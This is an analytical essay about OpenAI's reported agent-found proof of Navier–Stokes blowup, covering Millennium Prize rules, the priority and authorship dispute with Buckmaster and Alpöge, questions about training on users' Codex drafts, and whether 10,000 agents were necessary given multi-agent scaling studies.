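OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. The Next Web calls this the clearest signal of how the company rates its result against the prize's criteria, reasoning that anyone with an unambiguous solution would claim the money. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the announcement, where OpenAI states outright that it has resolved the prize problem.

OpenAI also could not have claimed the Millennium Prize in September. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, nobody can submit a solution directly. The institute considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians worldwide have generally accepted it. Even if such an outlet had published OpenAI's paper on September 8, 2026, the institute could not have considered it before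 September 2028.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) also gives the institute the sole right to award the prize and interpret the rules, and the institute offers no guidance beyond the published text. Fefferman's approval therefore isn't a ruling, although it is strong evidence of what the official problem was meant to allow. A Lean proof doesn't replace any of the three conditions, but it should make general acceptance easier.

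### The unforced problem since September

On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper arguing that the equations can also break down without a force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes the result as claimed but not yet confirmed, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released a numerical calculation that it depends on. The result covers both unbounded space and the periodic case, so it would rule out A and B if confirmed. It would also give a second proof of C and D, because zero is a permitted force.

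They used a different method from OpenAI's vortex and pulses. According to Tao, they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then used a rigorous argument to convert it into an exact solution. Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result and says the general strategy is clear, but the paper still needs to be written up properly. Buckmaster explained that after September the two "couldn't risk waiting".

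Their Lean code, roughly 600,000 lines long, assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. The kernel has therefore checked that the blowup follows if the profile exists. The proof that it exists depends on a separate computer calculation with interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower bounds instead of rounding. Faisal reported on November 21 that the authors had not yet released the profile or that calculation. They had published a cryptographic hash of the profile, which will let others confirm that the file eventually released is the one the authors had in November.

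## Whether the proof drew on other mathematicians' work

OpenAI announced its result about 12 hours after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had published related results, and both teams used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI's run could have depended on other people's work in four ways:

- Published research: the agents could read papers in their saved copy of the internet.
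- The rumor: OpenAI's staff heard that somebody had solved a Millennium problem.
- Knowledge of the method: someone could have told OpenAI how Buckmaster and Alpöge were attacking the problem.
- Private drafts: text that the two had entered into OpenAI's products could have become training data.

### The program of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Most recent attempts to find a blowup relied on computers. Researchers simulated a promising flow and then proved that the errors in the simulation were too small to matter. In a 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa, then Córdoba's doctoral student, developed techniques that needed no computer, which made the two of them outsiders in the field, according to Quanta Magazine.

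Their method builds a flow from infinitely many layers. Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, sets out the steps. Write the velocity as a sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ and so on, and let Uₙ be the sum of the first n layers. Require every Uₙ to solve the fluid equations, and subtract the equation for Uₙ₋₁ from the equation for Uₙ. For a fluid without friction, this leaves an equation for the newest layer:

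∂uₙ/∂t + (Uₙ₋₁ · ∇)uₙ + (uₙ · ∇)Uₙ₋₁ + (uₙ · ∇)uₙ = −∇pₙ + fₙ

The second term describes how the older layers carry the new one along. The third describes how differences in the older layers' velocity change the new layer, which can make it grow. The fourth is the new layer's effect on itself, which makes the equation so hard to solve. The method uses shapes for which this term nearly vanishes, such as a wave in which the fluid moves at right angles to the direction the wave varies. The rest of the equation is linear in uₙ and much easier to handle. The force fₙ absorbs the small errors.

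The layers then form a cascade. The force introduces a faint layer, the previous layer makes it grow, and the force then introduces the next one, which is finer and evolves faster. Suppose each layer moves half as fast as the previous one and has a quarter of its wavelength. The speeds add up to a finite total, but the velocity gradient doubles with every layer. If the layers also evolve quickly enough, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

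However, infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose the force for layer n has size 1/8ⁿ and a frequency of 4ⁿ. Each derivative multiplies its size by about 4ⁿ, so the first derivatives shrink by half from one layer to the next, but the second derivatives double. One can differentiate the total force once but not twice. *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023), by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, uses a force of roughly this smoothness, but Statement C requires a smooth force.

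With Fan Zheng, they then proved blowup for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, again with a rough force, in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations with a force* (2024). In another 2024 paper, on fluid seeping through a porous material, they kept every spatial derivative of the force bounded by approximating the motion of the layers more and more accurately as the blowup approached. This made the errors the force had to absorb small enough. So a technique for smoothing the force was public two years before OpenAI's run, although for a simpler equation.

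### What Buckmaster and Alpöge added

About a year before the announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to complete this program with the help of language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of that time. They worked through the literature, improved earlier results and eventually obtained blowup in a porous material with a force that is smooth in time as well as space.

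On August 15 they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid whose density varies slightly. They had checked the Euler proof in Lean by August 22. Buckmaster called the first version, which a model had written, "the most horrendous I have ever read".

They published all three results shortly before midnight on Monday, September 7. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers, saying outside pressure had forced them to publish before they could make the proofs readable. They hadn't solved Navier–Stokes. They believed they had a proof for the version with weaker friction, but held it back because the Lean check wasn't finished.

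Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Charles Fefferman called the two Spanish researchers the heroes of the story. The same night, Terence Tao commented that in principle the method did not seem far from a blowup for Navier–Stokes, according to *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the mathematics blog Quomodocumque.

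### How similar the proofs are

OpenAI's announcement says that its proofs and the pair's "differ significantly". But after Bubeck's press briefing the same day, Howlett reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof used a totally different one. Howlett attributes the Euler remark to Bubeck but doesn't make clear whether the Navier–Stokes remark was also his. The article calls the shared approach "forcing", so "similar" may mean only that both proofs use an outside force.

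| Proof | Friction | Force | What makes the flow blow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, Euler | None | Rough | Each layer amplifies the next |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, Euler | None | Smooth | Each layer amplifies the next |
| OpenAI, Euler | None | None | Each ripple amplifies the next |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Yes | Smooth | One vortex shrinks and speeds up, with pulses holding it in shape |

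The blowup mechanism in OpenAI's Euler proof is closer to the cascade than the one in its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's Euler paper notes that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also use one layer to amplify a more localized one, so "totally different" is too strong. Still, doing without a force is a major change, because every ripple then has to be present from the start.

The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to classify. Laín-Sanclemente, who has written papers with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, describes two main ways to construct a blowup. One uses a self-similar flow, which keeps its shape as it shrinks, and the other uses a cascade. The notes list both OpenAI papers under cascades, but the vortex in the Navier–Stokes paper is self-similar to leading order. Its pulses appear on finer and finer scales, like the layers of a cascade, but they draw energy from the surrounding flow and don't amplify one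 another in turn. The paper cites Daneri and Székelyhidi's work on the Euler equations for the idea that oscillations can supply a missing push.

The proof shares a strategy with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. It allows a force, adds infinitely many oscillations and keeps correcting the errors until the force is smooth. Even with a copy of Buckmaster and Alpöge's August drafts, OpenAI's agents would have had to find most of the construction themselves, because the proof is not the forced Euler proof with friction added.

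Similarity would also be weak evidence of copying, as a later paper illustrates. In *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu prove blowup without a force and say that they follow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Their proof shares unusual details with OpenAI's Euler proof. Both use a wave with a narrow, steep rise and a long, shallow fall, and both choose the starting flow by fixing where fluid particles must be at a later time. The proofs alone aren't enough to tell whether the later team learned from OpenAI's paper, which had been public since September, or whether both teams arrived at the same solutions to the same difficulties.

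### What the agents could have read

The agents very probably read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, since a search for earlier blowups with a force would have led to them. Quanta writes that both teams relied heavily on this work.

The paper that OpenAI published on September 8 listed 16 references, none of them by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. One was by Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol, on a different question about the same equations. OpenAI reportedly added references after readers complained, but it is unclear whether these include work by the two Spanish researchers. The version of OpenAI's Euler paper available in late October cites five papers that the two wrote together or with others.

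The short list doesn't show that the agents worked without these papers, since whoever wrote the introduction, a person or a model, may have left them out. Mathematicians are expected to build on published work and to cite it. Reading the papers would therefore have been proper, but on September 8 OpenAI failed to cite the people whose strategy its proof most resembles.

### What the rumor told OpenAI

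The rumor prompted the run, so it affected the timing. But it contained little mathematics, and it was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't solved any Millennium problem. OpenAI's decision to try all six open problems suggests that its staff didn't know on September 1 which two the rumor was about.

They learned more during the week. Bubeck says that Alpöge contacted an OpenAI employee on Wednesday, presumably September 2. Buckmaster says he emailed a prominent OpenAI mathematician on Thursday, September 3, to say that the rumor was probably about him and that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in. He didn't name the problem, but he specializes in fluid equations, so anyone who knew his work could have guessed the field.

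OpenAI says it moved its other agents to Navier–Stokes because of the Euler solution, which is reason enough. But the timings suggest that the move came late on Thursday or on Friday. If so, at least one person at OpenAI already had grounds to think that a fluids specialist had made a breakthrough, which could also have made Navier–Stokes look more promising. OpenAI's announcement says only that it "later realized" whom the rumor concerned, and gives no date.

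### Whether OpenAI knew the method

Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. When he heard on September 6 that OpenAI's proof used a force, he took this as a warning sign because few people were working on that version of the problem. According to Scientific American, most experts ignored the force because they assumed it did not affect whether the fluid blows up.

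OpenAI could have found this route without a leak, because the official problem includes it and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing blowup results with forces since 2023.

Buckmaster also says that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after information about his work had reached the company. OpenAI's own account also places the start of the run after the rumor, so the dispute is about how much the company knew. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew the pair's method before the calls on September 6, when the proof was already finished.

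Bubeck adds that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and so could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. That is a good reason to doubt that staff wrote any lemmas, but it is less convincing as an answer to Buckmaster, because passing on a hint such as "use a smooth force" takes no expertise. If the dated prompts showed that some groups received statements C and D in Fefferman's wording on September 1, a later leak of that hint could have added little.

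### The Codex drafts

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On September 6 he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says he was told that the model didn't look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI and its staff have since made several statements, which cover different things:

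| Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, September 8 | Researchers or agents seeing the pair's work before its release | Training on de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI's products |
| Bubeck at the briefing, September 8 | Using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt the models | Training |
| Noam Brown, after the dispute became public | Staff looking at the pair's prompts; live web access for the model | Training |
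| OpenAI to the New York Times, September 9 | Any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months, including through training | Older prompts, Alpöge's prompts and other products |

De-identified data is text from which a company has removed names and other personal details. This protects the user's identity but not an unpublished idea, since a proof contains the same mathematics without its author's name. OpenAI says in the announcement that such data from the pair is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" this.

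The strongest denial came a day later, on Wednesday evening, when OpenAI told the New York Times that any such influence was "categorically" impossible, according to Smithsonian Magazine, which names no spokesperson. This statement and the announcement can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because the announcement covers everything the pair did with OpenAI's products, while the later statement covers only one person's Codex prompts since about July 9.

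Those two months include the August breakthroughs and the drafts of the forced Euler proof, which would have been the most useful to a rival. The earlier prompts date from the months when the pair were studying the literature and working on porous materials. Much of that work was closer to what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published. So if OpenAI's statement is true, and Alpöge's own prompts didn't reach the training data another way, the drafts that could have reached it were probably the least valuable.

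The quoted statement doesn't explain how OpenAI can be so sure. The simplest explanation would be that OpenAI stopped collecting user data for this model before July 9, and it could easily publish the cutoff date. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists other facts that would help, including which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI's terms allowed training on that data, and the agents' logs. The logs would be especially useful if they showed the agents using a step that appears in the drafts but in no published paper.

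Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios that all the labs read users' chats and copy their ideas, but he offered no evidence about this case. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

### The dispute over authorship

By Buckmaster's account, the OpenAI mathematician answered his September 3 email the same day, asked for details so that they could avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week. On Friday, September 4, OpenAI asked for a meeting, and it asked again on Sunday, when he agreed. OpenAI's announcement mentions none of these earlier exchanges and says the company reached out after finishing the Lean check on September 6. If Buckmaster's dates are right, OpenAI had already asked for a meeting the day before its agents found the proof.

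According to The Next Web, Bubeck wrote in his first message to Alpöge, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." He says he believed at the time that the two had solved Navier–Stokes, and was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved Euler.

The sides then discussed how to publish. Buckmaster describes two offers. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both. Their accounts of the conversation differ mainly on these points:

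| Subject | Buckmaster | Bubeck |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on Navier–Stokes | Buckmaster would write it alone | Buckmaster would be lead author of a rewrite |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck said it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic |
| The pair's collaboration | Personal, with no involvement by either employer | They had admitted using internal Anthropic models |
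| Remark about Buckmaster's career | A threat | A very poor choice of words, which he retracted at once |

Bubeck and Buckmaster may disagree less about Alpöge than it seems. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, meaning the Euler papers. In his statement, Buckmaster mentions the removal when describing the offer of a paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck could have wanted Alpöge off that paper without asking for any change to the Euler papers, and he says he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work.

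Under that offer, Buckmaster would still have been accepting credit without his collaborator for a result neither of them had proved. His refusal is understandable, even if OpenAI meant the offer as recognition. Sam Altman backed Bubeck and said OpenAI had also offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. Buckmaster agrees that the prize came up. He says the conversation turned hostile when he threatened to go public about OpenAI's plans. Bubeck says he faced "a litany of slander" and felt that he was negotiating with Anthropic through Buckmaster.

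OpenAI has acknowledged that the pair reached the forced Euler result first, and nobody disputes that its system was first to prove statements C and D. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter on September 11 criticizing AI laboratories for putting speed ahead of verification and attribution. No settlement, joint statement or independent inquiry into the dispute appears to have followed.

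## Whether ten thousand agents were needed

Quanta Magazine opens its report by crediting the proof to a group of 10,000 agents, but OpenAI has reported no run with fewer. The group's size may have been necessary, or a smaller group with the same model and prompts might have found the same proof later.

### The argument from scale

The case for crediting the number of agents might go like this:

1. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof.
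2. One agent, or a small group, would not have found it.
3. Nothing else about the run explains the success.

Therefore the number of agents produced the proof.

Only the first claim has direct evidence. OpenAI doesn't report that any small group failed at Navier–Stokes when it had the final model and the Euler solution. Some smaller groups probably worked on the problem, since the groups varied in size. But any that worked on it early in the week had a less trained model and no Euler solution to study, and some groups were trying to prove that solutions always stay smooth.

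The third claim is the weakest, because OpenAI describes four other changes during the run. It switched the agents to a model with further training, gave them the Euler solution, used Codex to pass findings between groups, and took agents off the other Millennium problems. Any of the first three could have mattered more than the number of agents. The fourth was partly a change of scale, since that is how OpenAI put more agents on Navier–Stokes, but it may also have let the staff concentrate on one problem.

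All of this happened within about four days, so nobody can use the published account to separate the effects of the changes. Testing every combination of the four changes and two group sizes would take 32 setups, and each would need several runs because a single success or failure could be luck.

### What numbers alone can do

Suppose the agents never communicate, and each has the same small chance p of finding the proof. One agent fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent agents all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

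1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, then 10,000 agents have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. They would produce one success on average, but some runs would produce two or three and others none.

| Chance for each agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
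| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 makes a large difference only in the middle of the table. If each agent had a 1 in 100 chance of success, 1,000 agents would have been plenty, and if each had a 1 in a million chance, even 10,000 would probably have failed.

As long as the overall chance of success is small, making each agent ten times as likely to succeed has about the same effect as running ten times as many agents. A better model or a useful hint could therefore have helped as much as thousands of extra agents.

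The success slightly favors a high p over a low one, because a higher p makes success more likely. The higher p was, the fewer agents OpenAI needed. If several agents or groups reached a proof separately, that would also point to a high p, but OpenAI mentions only one group.

### Why copies of one model are not independent

The formula assumes that the agents succeed or fail independently of one another. But OpenAI's agents ran on the same model, so they had the same knowledge and much the same habits. If the model tends to overlook an idea, most of its copies probably will too.

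Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can come up with the key idea. If it can, each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the proof, and if it can't, no agent will find it. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per agent, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds falls from 63% to 10%, and adding another million agents would not raise it above 10%.

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent attempts that N correlated ones are worth:

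N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. In the example above, ρ is only about 0.0009, yet the 10,000 attempts are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. If ρ were 0.01, they would be equivalent to 99, and adding agents could never raise that above 100. The formula comes from the study of averages, so it is only a rough guide to rare successes.

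*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies this formula to teams of up to 30 agents. Each agent answered a question alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own twice. On 724 hard multiple-choice questions, large teams of copies of one small model gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents. On 1,017 numerical word problems, the figure was about 1.8, but it rose to about 6 when each agent reread only its own earlier answer. Reading the others' answers had therefore removed most of the variety.

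The same experiment included a kind of placebo, in which the agents saw answers to unrelated questions. On the word problems, this worked about as well as rereading their own answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the improvement people usually attribute to debate comes from taking a second look.

This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's design, but the results don't carry over directly. Agents can vary much more in how they approach an open problem than in how they answer a question with four options. A search for a proof also needs only one success that the other agents can recognize, while a majority vote needs most of the agents to be right.

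OpenAI gave its groups different versions of the problem and encouraged different approaches, which provided some protection against sameness. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that only mixing different models increased the maximum variety. But in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), Yang, Qu and colleagues found that different instructions can also help. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, going from 2 to 16 voting agents with the same assigned persona raised accuracy from 86.5% to 89.7%. Giving the 16 agents different personas raised it to 92.1%. Across seven sets of tasks, two different agents could match 16 identical ones.

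### What messages can add

Agents that exchange messages can be far more likely to find a proof than the same number working separately. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of finding any given one. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10 billion chance of finding all five. If the agents share what they find, each lemma needs only one agent to find it.

| Number of agents | Chance without sharing | Chance with sharing |
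|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 300 | 1 in 33 million | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | nearly 100% |

This is probably the best argument for running many agents on a long proof. In this example, though, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 adds almost nothing. Harder lemmas would need more agents. The example also assumes that the agents know which lemmas they need and can recognize a correct one, which is much of the difficulty in research.

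Messages can also spread a false lemma, and many agents may build on it before one of them notices. Keeping the agents apart doesn't solve this by itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, because nobody checked an agent's work before it went into the final answer. Errors grew 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. Codex could have checked the groups' findings when it consolidated them, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

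### Experiments with larger groups

Kim and colleagues also compared teams with single agents, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They kept the tools, instructions and amount of computing the same, so the members of a team had to share the computing that a single agent had to itself.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the previous one, separate agents did 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent solved more than 45% of the time. A single agent's success rate on Navier–Stokes was presumably far below that.

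The proof involves both a search for a design and a chain of dependent steps, and extra agents help much more with the search. Agents can test a thousand candidate vortices at once, but each round of corrections to the flow has to start from the errors the previous round left.

Larger groups also have more trouble coordinating. *AgentsNet* (2025) tested networks of agents on tasks such as choosing a leader or agreeing on an answer. Performance fell steadily as the networks grew from 20 agents to 100, and was close to zero at 100. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far weaker than current models.

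A larger group of agents can get more done even when it coordinates poorly. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 reduced the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.8% to 73.2% and that of o3-mini from 95.4% to 46.8%, but most of the models tested still completed more tasks in total. A company with plenty of chips may accept that waste if it wants an answer quickly.

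In older studies, the benefit of adding agents varied. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites one study in which performance peaked at four agents and another that found modest gains up to 40. The largest system in the review had more than 1,000 agents, and its performance grew logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in agents added about the same amount. If that held for OpenAI's system, going from 100 agents to 10,000 would have improved performance only as much as going from 1 to 100.

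None of these experiments used close to 10,000 agents, and most used models that hadn't been trained to work in large teams. OpenAI had reportedly spent a year on such training. Newer models still had trouble working together, though. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published less than three weeks before OpenAI's run, found that Claude agents worked well with other agents they could treat as tools, sending clear requests and getting clear answers. They had more trouble with long-lived peers when nobody was clearly in charge. OpenAI's run shows that a very large group can overcome such problems well enough to produce a proof, but it doesn't show how many of the agents did useful work.

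### Projects that formalized known proofs

The projects closest in size translated existing proofs into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete Lean version, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

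| Project | Kind of work | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Euler | New proof | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | New proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours from the first launch |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes in Lean | Formalization | Not stated | 17 hours |
| Anthropic, Fermat | Formalization | Dozens | 11 days |
| Anthropic, Fermat again | Formalization | 1,000 | 30 hours |
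| Axiom, finite simple groups | Formalization | Dozens | 24 days |

Anthropic's project shows how much organization matters. In several early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a proof-tracking tool that maps how the theorems depend on one another, so each agent could see what to prove next. The final run used about six billion output tokens, less than a twentieth of the Navier–Stokes total.

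Two months later, Anthropic repeated the work with a much larger group, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 with general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They finished in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast as the 11-day run (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

This is the closest thing to a public comparison of group sizes on the same theorem, but Anthropic also changed the model and the tools. The larger group probably used more agent time. If all 1,000 agents ran for 30 hours, they worked 30,000 agent-hours, while 50 agents running for 11 days would have worked 13,200. The larger group finished much sooner, but it doesn't seem to have used its agents more efficiently, despite having a better model.

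Formalization suits large groups of agents because they can see many of the pieces in advance. Axiom gave its agents a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published with the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Lean also confirms each finished piece, so other agents can rely on it without checking the argument themselves. The search for a new proof starts without a reliable blueprint, and an agent may spend days on a lemma that turns out to be false or useless.

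Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, makes a similar distinction. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks the achievement shows what formalization can now do but teaches us nothing about mathematics.

Formalizing a proof and searching for one overlap. Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published proof, including one in the Unbalanced Group Theorem that required a different route, and the project produced a new result in group theory. But its agents started with a proof that experts already accepted, so these projects are better evidence about the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra spent on the Lean version than about the search for the proof.

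### New proofs with fewer agents

OpenAI's own results are the best evidence that new mathematics doesn't always need a huge group of agents. Nearly 100 agents were enough for the Euler problem, and almost all of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single agent and a single prompt. Some of the success on Navier–Stokes must therefore come from the ability of the individual agents.

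That doesn't mean one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes, because the October results include only problems on which the method worked. The model may also have improved since early September.

No independent proof of OpenAI's forced theorem by a smaller group of agents appears to exist. Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* only explains OpenAI's construction. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* clears a small region inside any given smooth flow and places a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup there, so it isn't a separate proof that the blowup exists.

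The closest candidate is Alpöge and Buckmaster's unforced result from November, which also implies statements C and D. But it is unclear how many agents they used, and they had months of earlier work on related problems to build on.

OpenAI could directly test whether it needed 10,000 agents by giving a smaller group the same model, saved web pages and prompts. At the original run's average rate, 100 agents would write about 1.3 billion tokens in 88 hours, which would cost $65,000 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price. Ten such runs would cost a tenth as much as the original output.

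If all ten failed, 100 agents might be too few, or they might just need more than 88 hours. To write as much as the original group, 100 agents would need about a year at that rate, and 1,000 would need 37 days. If the proof required that much work however OpenAI divided it, 1,000 agents starting on September 1 would have finished around October 8. OpenAI had heard that others had solved two Millennium problems, so it had a reason to pay for a faster answer.
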